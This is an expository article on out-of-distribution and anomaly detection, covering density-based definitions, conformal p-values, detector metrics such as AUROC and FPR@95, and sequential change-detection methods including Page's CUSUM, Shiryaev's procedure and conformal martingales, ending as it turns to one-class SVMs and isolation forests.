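# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection in deep and shallow models

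## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection identifies observations that deviate from normal data. Out-of-distribution detection, a closely related task that developed around trained models, identifies inputs that come from a different source than the model's training data. Engineers want both for much the same reason. A model's measured accuracy holds for inputs like its training examples, but the model still produces an answer for any other input, often with no outward sign that the answer may be unreliable.

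In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits. The network can only output a digit from 0 to 9, and when given random noise, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. For characters from printed typefaces, the average was 92%. Both averages were higher than the 86% for the handwritten digits it misclassified.

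In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) recount that statisticians had formal definitions of "discordant observations" as early as the 19th century. Those statisticians mostly wanted to find bad measurements, fraud or faults in the data. The deep-learning work that began around 2016 tried to make overconfident networks abstain. Both lines of work came to measure how far a new observation lies from known data, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) complain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the research communities developed in isolation, under five different names.

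### Normal data as a region of high density

The training distribution is the probability distribution that generates the training data. For a training set of cat photographs, it describes how often each kind of photograph would turn up if someone kept collecting them the same way forever. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

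Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where normal data are very improbable. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of normal data at a point $x$, the anomalies are all the points with $p(x) \le \tau$, for some small threshold $\tau$. This definition is useful only if normal data are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible inputs, which they call the concentration assumption. For example, the standard bell curve extends over the whole number line, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The assumption doesn't require anomalies to be concentrated.

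What a detector tries to estimate is a density level set, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the normal data:

$$C_\alpha = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\}, \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\alpha.$$

For the bell curve and α = 0.05, that region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The detector flags everything outside it, including 5% of normal observations. So α is a false-alarm rate that somebody has to choose. A smaller α gives fewer false alarms but widens the region, so the detector can miss more real anomalies.

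Nobody knows the true density in most applications, so the detector has to work from a sample. Estimating the whole density amounts to estimating every level set at once, which Ruff and colleagues note generally requires the most data. Some methods therefore estimate only a single boundary. The sample may also contain anomalies. If a machine was already wearing out, unnoticed, while engineers recorded its "normal" behaviour, the estimated region will include the wear.

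### Anomalies, outliers, novelties and shifts

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Ruff and colleagues distinguish three terms using an example in which the normal data are cats. A dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, because it comes from a different process. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, and the model should be updated to include it. Ruff and colleagues call all three anomalies, since the methods for finding them are essentially the same. Yang and colleagues use "outlier detection" differently, to mean cleaning a dataset when all the observations, good and bad, are available at once.

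An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the normal data, and anomalous in the density sense if it falls where normal data are sparse. An input can be one without being the other. The LaPerm fell in a sparse region but still belonged to the cat distribution, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the general point that a low-density input does not necessarily indicate a shift. An OOD input can also fall where normal data are common, and a detector based on density then has no basis for flagging it.

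Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. Roughly, it requires almost all of the new distribution's probability to lie where the training distribution has none. Two overlapping bell curves with different means don't meet this definition, even though they are different distributions. The definition suits a benchmark that tests whether a detector can tell cars from animals better than it suits data from a sensor that drifts a little each week.

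Researchers also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels don't, as when photographs are blurry or come from a new camera. Semantic shift introduces classes or concepts that were missing from the training data. An image classifier should ideally keep working under covariate shift and decline to answer under semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a blurry dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, even though it is out-of-distribution in the statistical sense. Whether a detector is wrong to flag the blurry dog depends on the application. In medical image classification, for example, Yang and colleagues note that a cautious designer may want the model to reject any departure from the training data, including blur. Zhang and colleagues found that adding covariate-shifted images to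 the familiar side of their test caused serious difficulty for all current methods.

Semantic shifts come in degrees. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD. They treat house numbers, textures and handwritten digits as far OOD, which is usually easier to detect. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, they found it hard to say which test sets are near in meaning, so they grouped them by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is practical but a little circular, because "near" then means only that a test set was hard for the detectors of 2023.

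In data that arrive over time, an isolated anomaly differs from a lasting change in the distribution. A single odd reading from a pump may be a glitch, and the next thousand readings may be fine. After a lasting change, the readings follow a different distribution, even if each one looks ordinary. Ruff and colleagues describe the related case of a group anomaly, a set or sequence of points that is improbable as a whole although each point might look normal on its own. Detecting a lasting change requires a method that accumulates evidence over many observations, such as Page's cumulative-sum test.

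### Scores, thresholds and features

Nearly every detector computes an anomaly score $s(x)$, which is higher for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when $s(x) \ge \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. If the detector estimates the density, it can use the negative logarithm of that estimate as the score. A score is more useful than a yes or no because it ranks the inputs and lets the user change the threshold later.

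The best threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed anomalies. Ruff and colleagues give two examples from finance. A bank with a fixed number of fraud analysts can investigate only so many cases a day, so it wants as many real frauds as possible among the cases with the highest scores. A card company that automatically blocks a card after each alarm annoys a customer with every false alarm, so it would rather cap the false alarms and catch as much fraud as it can within that limit.

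Inside the score, Ruff and colleagues separate the feature map, which turns the raw input into a list of numbers, from the model, which judges those numbers. (Their full scheme also covers the training loss, the regularisation that restrains the fit, and whether the inference is Bayesian.) Take a model that measures squared distance from a central point $c$:

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2.$$

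Here $\phi$ is the feature map. A detector is shallow if $\phi$ returns the raw measurements unchanged or applies a kernel (a similarity formula that the designer picks in advance), and deep if $\phi$ is a neural network that learned its features from data. Both kinds calculate distance the same way.

The choice of features matters most when the relevant differences are semantic. A white cat can be closer in raw pixels to a white dog than to a black cat, so pixel distance is a poor way to tell the species apart. Features that respond to whiskers and slit pupils would work better, but a network trained only on normal data may not learn them. A deep network may add nothing when the data is a table with six well-chosen measurements per row.

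### From a score to a p-value

A raw score of 7.3 means nothing by itself. Conformal calibration gives it a meaning by ranking it among the scores of held-out normal inputs. Suppose the detector has already been through training, and $n$ further normal inputs have received scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

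*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses low scores to mark outliers, so its inequality is reversed. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, whatever the scores measure.

With 99 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, when the new score exceeds all 99. An alarm at $p \le 0.05$ means the new score is among the top five of all 100 scores. A team that wants no more than one false alarm per thousand normal inputs needs at least 999 calibration scores before this rule can raise any alarm.

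The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that model fitting and calibration must stay separate. A detector tends to give low scores to the points it was fitted to, so a threshold based on them would be too low, and ordinary new inputs would exceed it. Covariate shift also breaks the assumption. After a change of camera, normal scenes may score higher than the calibration scenes did, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

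Even when exchangeability holds, the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the average over all the calibration sets a user might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as they keep using it. With 99 independent calibration scores and an alarm at $p \le 0.05$, roughly one calibration set in six gives an actual false-alarm rate above 7%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that remain valid for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, though these sometimes lead to fewer detections.

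Sharing one calibration set also generally makes the p-values of different test inputs dependent, even when the inputs themselves are independent (*Beyond Validity*, 2026). This dependence can inflate the error rate when the p-values are pooled. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. With large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%.

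Valid conformal p-values don't guarantee that a detector will detect OOD inputs well. Scores drawn from a random number generator would also give valid p-values, but the detector would flag OOD inputs no more often than normal ones.

### Measuring a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

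Deploying a detector requires choosing one threshold, though, and AUROC doesn't help with that choice. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) argues that the usual metrics don't take enough account of it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that fully separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs gets a perfect AUROC whether the gap between their scores is narrow or wide. The paper proposes a metric that penalises a narrow gap.

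FPR@95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is measured at a single threshold. From here on, it means the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The "false positives" are missed OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is a miss rate, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold is 5% by construction. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define it this way in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. In one of their comparisons, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the older method had a high AUROC of 0.953 but missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images at this threshold. Their own method reduced FPR@95 to 4.3%, while AUROC rose only to 0.991.

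The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which group the researcher labels "positive". Labelling OOD inputs positive instead of in-distribution ones leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it turns FPR@95 into the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) labelled in-distribution images positive, and Zhang and colleagues reversed this in version 1.5. Papers from 2026 still use both conventions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted OOD inputs, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. One survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the metric as a miss rate and then describes it as a sign of "false alarms" in the same paragraph.

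Detectors that monitor a stream of data are also scored on detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A monitor that flags 5% of normal readings will give a false alarm about once every 20 normal readings, and raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually lengthens the delay.

None of these numbers reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 correct alarms, plus 495 false ones from the 9,900 in-distribution inputs. Only 16% of the 590 alarms are correct, so a person who checks them all will soon expect each one to be false.

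Benchmarks can hide the problem because OOD inputs are often far more common in them than in real use. The experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD input for every five in-distribution ones. At that ratio, 79% of the same detector's alarms would be right, but its AUROC would be the same as when OOD inputs are rare. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) tracks the share of alarms that are right as the detector catches more of the OOD inputs. It therefore does change with how common those inputs are, which also makes its values hard to compare between test sets with different mixes. If one input in a hundred is OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%, with no loss of detections, for even half of the alarms to be right.

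## Page's cumulative-sum test: detecting a change in a stream of measurements

A factory scale weighs each bottle after a machine fills it. Engineers subtract the target weight from each reading and divide by the usual spread, so normal readings follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At some unknown time a valve wears out, the mean jumps to 1, and the readings follow N(1,1) from then on. About 83% of readings after the jump still fall between −1.96 and 1.96, compared with 95% before it, so few look odd on their own.

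The control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories around 1930 gives an alarm when a single reading crosses a fixed limit. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), engineers use it widely because it is simple, but it can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier readings. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, builds on a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

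### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test chooses between two explanations of a sample. Here they are that all the readings come from N(0,1), with density $f_0$, or that they all come from N(1,1), with density $f_1$. Each reading $x$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio:

$$Z(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = -\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = x - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A reading is evidence for N(1,1) if it is above 0.5 and against it if it is below. The inspector subtracts 0.5 from each reading, adds up the results, and stops when the total reaches an upper limit, accepting N(1,1), or a lower limit, accepting N(0,1). With limits at 4.6 and −4.6, each kind of error has a probability of at most about 1%, and the test needs about ten readings on average. A test with a fixed sample size needs 22 for the same error probabilities.

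Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error probabilities as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer readings on average, whichever explanation is true. The proof requires independent readings, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky note in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), their review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work.

### Page's recursion

The factory's problem is different because some readings come from before the jump and some from after it. If the jump came at reading $k$, the evidence for it at time $t$ is $Z_k + \dots + Z_t$, but nobody knows $k$. Page's test uses the largest of these sums over all choices of $k$, or zero if they are all negative.

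That looks expensive, since each new reading adds another candidate for $k$. But the new reading also adds the same $Z_t$ to every existing candidate, so the leader stays in the lead. The only question is whether its sum has fallen below zero, in which case a fresh start is better. One number is therefore enough:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm as soon as $S_t \ge h$. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes CUSUM as a repeated version of Wald's test with an upper limit only. Whenever the sum falls to zero, one test ends without an alarm and the next one begins.

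The reset at zero stops a long normal period from delaying the alarm. A normal reading lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so without a reset the total would be near −500 after 1,000 normal readings. After the jump it would rise by 0.5 per reading, so it would take about 1,000 more bottles to get back to zero.

Here is a short run with a low threshold, $h = 3$. The mean jumps after the sixth reading.

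| Reading | $x$ | $x - 0.5$ | Total without reset | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −3.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −2.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

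The alarm comes at reading 11, the fifth after the jump, although no single reading is higher than 2.1. The total without a reset has reached only 0.9 by then. The last zero, at reading 6, gives an estimate of when the jump happened.

### False alarms and delay

Statisticians usually measure false alarms in a stream by the mean time to false alarm, which is the average number of readings before an alarm if nothing ever changes. For CUSUM this mean is at least $e^h$, so setting $h = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings.

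The guarantee follows from viewing the procedure as a series of repeated tests. While nothing changes, the likelihood ratio in each test averages 1, so its probability of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. It therefore takes at least 1,000 tests, on average, to produce a false alarm. Each test uses at least one reading, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 readings.

The delay depends on how fast the sum climbs after the change. Its average climb per reading is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from $f_1$ can be told apart from data from $f_0$:

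$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = E_1[Z(x)],$$

where $Z$ is the log-likelihood ratio and $E_1$ is the average over readings that follow $f_1$.

In the factory example this is 0.5, the average of $x - 0.5$ when $x$ has mean 1. At 0.5 per reading, the sum takes about 14 readings to climb 6.9. This first-order estimate leaves out details such as how far the sum overshoots the threshold.

For a jump of size $\mu$ the divergence is $\mu^2/2$, so halving the jump quadruples the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings. The change is impossible to spot by eye, but a test closely related to CUSUM detects it roughly 500 readings after it occurs.

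A one-reading limit of 3.09 also has a mean time to false alarm of 1,000, because a normal reading exceeds it with probability 1 in 1,000. After the mean jumps to 1, a reading exceeds the limit only 1.8% of the time, so the average wait is about 55 readings. This comparison understates CUSUM's advantage, because 1,000 is only a lower bound on its mean time to false alarm. David Siegmund's approximation gives about 6,400 for $h = 6.9$. Lowering $h$ to about 5.1 reduces the mean time to false alarm to 1,000 and shortens the delay to 10 or 11 readings. The advantage disappears for large jumps. If the mean jumps to 3, both methods need between two and three readings.

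Even with a mean time of 1,000 readings to a false alarm, the one-reading limit still gives a false alarm within the first 100 normal readings about 10% of the time.

### Lorden, Moustakides and Shiryaev

Page didn't prove that his test was the best available. No rule has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, so in 1971 Lorden judged rules by their worst case, meaning the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time, after the worst possible earlier readings.

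*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes Lorden's proof that, among all rules with a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately $\ln\gamma / D(f_1 \| f_0)$, and that CUSUM with $h = \ln\gamma$ achieves it. The ratio of the smallest delay to this approximation approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows without limit. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every $\gamma$, not only in the limit, provided that $h$ makes the mean time to false alarm exactly $\gamma$. Both results assume independent readings, a single abrupt change, and full knowledge of $f_0$ and $f_1$.

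Lorden's measure is pessimistic, so in 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed keeping the worst time of change but averaging over the earlier readings. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times instead of taking the largest, comes within a constant of the best delay by Pollak's measure. Moustakides later connected the two measures by imagining an adversary who chooses when the change happens. Lorden's measure fits an adversary who can watch the readings. Pollak's is closer to the case of a worn valve, because it fits an adversary who can't see them.

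Albert Shiryaev's procedure, from 1963, treats the time of change as random. Each reading has the same small probability $\rho$ of being the first one after the change, if the change hasn't happened yet. The procedure keeps track of $p_t$, the probability that the change has already happened given the readings so far. Before each new reading this probability rises slightly, to $\tilde p = p_{t-1} + (1 - p_{t-1})\rho$, and the reading then updates it by Bayes' rule:

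$$p_t = \frac{\tilde p\, e^{Z_t}}{\tilde p\, e^{Z_t} + 1 - \tilde p}.$$

The procedure raises an alarm when $p_t$ reaches a threshold. Among all rules with the same probability of an alarm before the change, this one has the shortest average delay, again for independent readings and known distributions. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulation of the jump from N(0,1) to N(1,1) with $\rho = 0.01$, a threshold of about 0.999 gave a false alarm in 0.056% of runs and an average delay of 18.6 readings.

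Shiryaev's approach also helps when each measurement costs money. A variant with a second, lower threshold skips measurements while $p_t$ is small. In the cases that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, it cut the measurement cost before the change by more than half and lengthened the delay by less than 10%.

### When the size of the jump is unknown

The increment $x - 0.5$ is right only for a jump of 1. If the mean rises to 0.5, the sum has no upward trend, and by Siegmund's approximation it takes about 65 readings to reach 6.9. If the mean rises to 0.25, the sum still drifts downward, and the alarm takes about 400 readings. A downward jump makes alarms even rarer than they were before the change, so engineers who need to detect jumps in both directions run a second CUSUM with the signs of the readings reversed.

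The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the size of the jump from the data. For each possible starting time $k$, it finds the new mean that fits the readings since $k$ best, and computes the evidence for a jump to that mean. For readings with standard deviation 1, the result is

$$G_t = \max_{k \le t} \frac{(x_k + \dots + x_t)^2}{2\,(t-k+1)}.$$

In the short run above, the best starting time at reading 11 is reading 7. The five readings from 7 to 11 add up to 6.5, so the estimated jump is 1.3 and $G$ is 4.2, slightly higher than the 4.0 from CUSUM. But estimating the jump from the data also produces higher values for normal readings, so the threshold has to be higher too.

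Lorden proved that a version of this test has the same first-order delay for every size of jump as a CUSUM designed for that size. The test takes more computation than CUSUM because it has to go back over old readings each time instead of updating a single number. In 1998, Lai proposed limiting the search to a window of recent readings.

Another option is to estimate the new distribution as readings arrive and use the latest estimate in the CUSUM update. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that this is difficult because an estimate from a long stretch of readings includes many from before the change, while one from a short stretch is noisy.

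Engineers can also design the test for the hardest case they need to detect. If only rises of 0.5 or more matter, they can run an ordinary CUSUM for a rise of exactly 0.5. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* develops this approach for classes of distributions and keeps the simple recursion. Such a test detects a larger jump more slowly than a CUSUM designed for that jump, but Veeravalli and Banerjee note that it can outperform the generalised likelihood ratio test for some sizes of change when the false-alarm requirement is moderate.

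### When the distributions are unknown

Sometimes nobody can write down $f_0$ or $f_1$ at all. Kernel two-sample tests then compare recent readings with a reference sample, using a kernel $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two readings are. The usual statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,E\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent readings from the reference distribution, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent recent ones. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only in that case.

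With the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the average similarity for N(0,1) and N(1,1) is 0.577 within each group and 0.489 between them, so the kernel statistic is 0.177. If the scale begins to stick, so that the readings keep a mean of 0 but their standard deviation halves, the CUSUM for a rise in the mean becomes even less likely to raise an alarm, while the kernel statistic rises from 0 to 0.06. These values are exact for the distributions, and estimates from a sample also contain noise.

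Comparing all pairs of readings takes too long on a fast stream. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, list several shortcuts, including blocks, sliding windows and random approximations of the kernel. They note that performance then depends on choices such as the window length. A 2025 method by Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun doesn't use windows.

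Conformal test martingales use conformal p-values, which rank each reading by how strange it is compared with others. If the readings are independent and all come from the same distribution, whatever it is, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a change, small p-values usually become more common.

The test turns this into a betting game. A gambler starts with one coin and bets on each new p-value. In the simplest scheme that Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues tried in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the gambler's fortune is multiplied by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. When p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the fortune is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. The chance that the fortune ever reaches $C$ is then at most $1/C$. Ten p-values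 below 0.5 in a row multiply the fortune by about 58.

The game has the same weakness as a running total without a reset. One win and one loss together multiply the fortune by 0.75, so after 50 of each it is less than a millionth of a coin. Volkhonskiy and colleagues therefore applied Page's reset to the logarithm of the fortune. With the reset, the $1/C$ bound on ever giving a false alarm no longer holds, but Vladimir Vovk later proved that this version has a guaranteed mean time to false alarm.

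Volkhonskiy and colleagues tested their detectors on the jump from N(0,1) to N(1,1). The detectors had 200 normal readings for training, the jump came at reading 100, and the thresholds allowed a false alarm before the jump in 5% of runs. The simple betting scheme, with distance to the seven nearest training readings as the measure of strangeness, took 34 readings on average to detect the jump. A form of CUSUM designed for normal distributions with unknown means took 62. Another betting scheme, which averages over many possible bets, took 193 with the same measure of strangeness, so the delay depended heavily on the betting scheme.

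They also report a delay of 6 readings for CUSUM when both distributions are known. That figure looks too low, since Siegmund's approximation gives about 10 for this rate of false alarms. Not knowing the distributions may therefore add less delay than their comparison suggests.

### New results from 2026

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that the earlier conformal methods can be very slow to detect a change. In one of their examples, the delay of a martingale without a reset grows in proportion to the length of the normal period. Versions with a reset can also be slow, for example when the gambler bets on high readings but the change makes readings cluster in the middle of their range. The delay can then grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the guaranteed mean time to false alarm, while the best possible delay grows only like $\ln\gamma$. For $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the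 square root is 100 and the logarithm is 9.2.

Their own method starts a new betting game at every reading and combines the fortunes using weights. It learns which bets to make by building a histogram of the ranks in each short block of readings, then betting during the next block on the ranks that have become more common. If every game has the same weight, the method guarantees a minimum mean time to false alarm. If the weights shrink so that they add up to at most 1, it limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm.

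For independent readings, the delay is approximately $\ln\gamma / D(f_1 \| f_0)$, the same as for Lorden's CUSUM with known distributions. This holds in the limit as the change comes later, when the method has had many normal readings to learn from. In a simulation with a fixed bet and a jump of 1.2, restarting alone cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350, with the largest gain for the latest changes. However, the full method's published algorithm makes about 500,000 updates at the thousandth reading, compared with one for CUSUM.

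Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also show that no method can fully solve the problem of detecting an early change. If the change comes after 20 readings, only those 20 readings distinguish the stream from one that always followed the new distribution. Later readings add no information about the old distribution. Some rules limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm, whatever the old distribution is. If the old and new distributions overlap, as two bell curves do, any such rule always has some chance of never detecting the change.

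Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, assume only that the distributions before and after the change belong to some broad family, not which members they are or which way the change goes. For each member, their method measures the evidence that the stream, from some starting time onward, doesn't come from that member. It raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong against every member, so that no single distribution in the family fits the whole stream.

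With a threshold $A$, the mean time to false alarm is at least $A$, and the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ readings is at most $m/A$. The second guarantee rules out a method that often gives early false alarms but has a good average. For a jump in the mean from $\mu$ to $\nu$, with fluctuations no wilder than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the delay is at most about

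$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln A}{(\mu-\nu)^2}.$$

For the factory example with $A = 1000$, this is again about 14 readings. The result holds only if the change comes after many more than $\ln A$ normal readings, but not exponentially many.

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also starts a new test at every reading, but its tests use a classifier. The delay is at most the time that the test started right after the change would take on its own, so any bound on a single test's time also bounds the delay.

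### When there are many sensors

Suppose the machine has 100 sensors instead of one. For each sensor, we add up the readings since a candidate time of change and divide by the square root of their number. If nothing has changed, this standardised sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can combine the sensors by adding up the squares of their standardised sums, which gives a total with a standard deviation of about 14 from noise alone. A shift of 4 in one sensor's standardised sum is easy to miss because it raises the total by only 16 on average, whereas a shift of 1 in all 100 raises it by 100. Using the largest standardised sum instead of the total makes the large shift in one sensor easier to detect, but the small shifts in all of them harder.

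In 2017 Hock Peng Chan proposed a score that works in both situations. If $U_n$ is the standardised sum for sensor $n$, and $U_n^+$ is the same number with negative values set to zero, the score is

$$\sum_n \log\!\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\,\lambda\, e^{(U_n^+)^2/4}\right), \qquad \lambda = 2(\sqrt{2}-1).$$

Here $p_0$ is a guess at the share of affected sensors, and the constant $\lambda$ makes the exponential term average 1 when nothing has changed. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a standardised sum of 1 adds 0.006 to the score, while a sum of 5 adds 3.8. Noise from unaffected sensors therefore adds little, and many moderate shifts can still add up. The alarm depends on the highest score over all candidate times in a window.

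Yudong Chen, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth published a detector in 2022 that doesn't need to search through past times. It runs several CUSUMs on each sensor, for upward and downward jumps of different sizes. The time since each CUSUM's last reset estimates how long ago the change happened. The detector then adds up the readings of all the other sensors over that period. It raises an alarm if one sensor shows strong evidence by itself, if a few other sensors show large shifts, or if many show small ones. The amount of computation per reading depends on the number of sensors, not the length of the stream.

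Both detectors assume independent, normally distributed readings and a known normal state. Researchers have since tried them on simulated agents, whose observations fit those assumptions poorly.

A simpler approach reduces each observation to one number, such as an anomaly score or a model's prediction error, and runs CUSUM on that. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that this can lose information about the change. No score can increase the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, and a score preserves all of it only if the likelihood ratio can be recovered from the score. Suppose the readings of two independent sensors both jump by 1. The divergence is 1 for the pair, and the sum of the readings preserves it, but using one sensor alone keeps only 0.5 and doubles the detection delay.

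### When readings depend on earlier ones

The guarantees so far assume that readings are independent, or at least exchangeable, and factory data often violate this. A slow change in room temperature can push ten bottles in a row slightly over the target. Suppose each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Runs of high readings are then common even when the valve is fine, and CUSUM adds them up as if each were new evidence. A rough calculation for $h = 6.9$ gives a mean time to false alarm of less than 100 readings, compared with 6,400 when readings are independent.

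Conformal martingales have a similar problem. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* explains that they test whether the readings in the stream as a whole are still exchangeable. Correlated readings aren't, so an alarm may correctly indicate a lack of exchangeability even though nothing has happened to the machine.

The standard remedy is to model the dependence by replacing each density in the likelihood ratio with a conditional density given the earlier readings. In the example, the test predicts each reading as half of the previous one and uses the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm guarantee if the model is right, but detection is slower because correlated readings carry less information. After a jump of 1, the errors have a mean of only 0.5, and the first-order delay rises from 14 readings to about 41.

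Lai proved in 1998 that CUSUM with conditional densities is still optimal to first order for a wide range of dependent data. The main condition is that the average log-likelihood ratio per reading converges to a positive constant after the change. The one-number recursion generally fails for dependent data, as Tartakovsky and colleagues point out, so Lai again limited the search to the last $m$ readings. A threshold of $\ln(2m/\alpha)$ keeps the probability of a false alarm within any $m$ consecutive readings below $\alpha$. For $m = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 9.9.

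Lai's method still needs a model of the dependence. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) drops that requirement for Markov data, in which each reading depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. The test estimates the normal behaviour from the data. It follows earlier work on independent readings that replaced the unknown likelihood with a universal code, a compression method that needs no model of the data. Saha and Ramdas extend their own method to a simple Markov system that switches between two states, such as running and jammed. They prove both kinds of false-alarm guarantee for detecting a change in the switching probabilities when those probabilities are unknown before and after the change.

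## One-class SVMs and isolation forests: finding anomalies in tables of data

A water company records the temperature and pressure of a pump in a table, one row per minute. Some rows were probably recorded as the pump was starting to fail, but nobody has marked which ones. The methods in this section give each row its own anomaly score without using the order of the rows, unlike CUSUM, which detects a lasting change and needs the readings in order.

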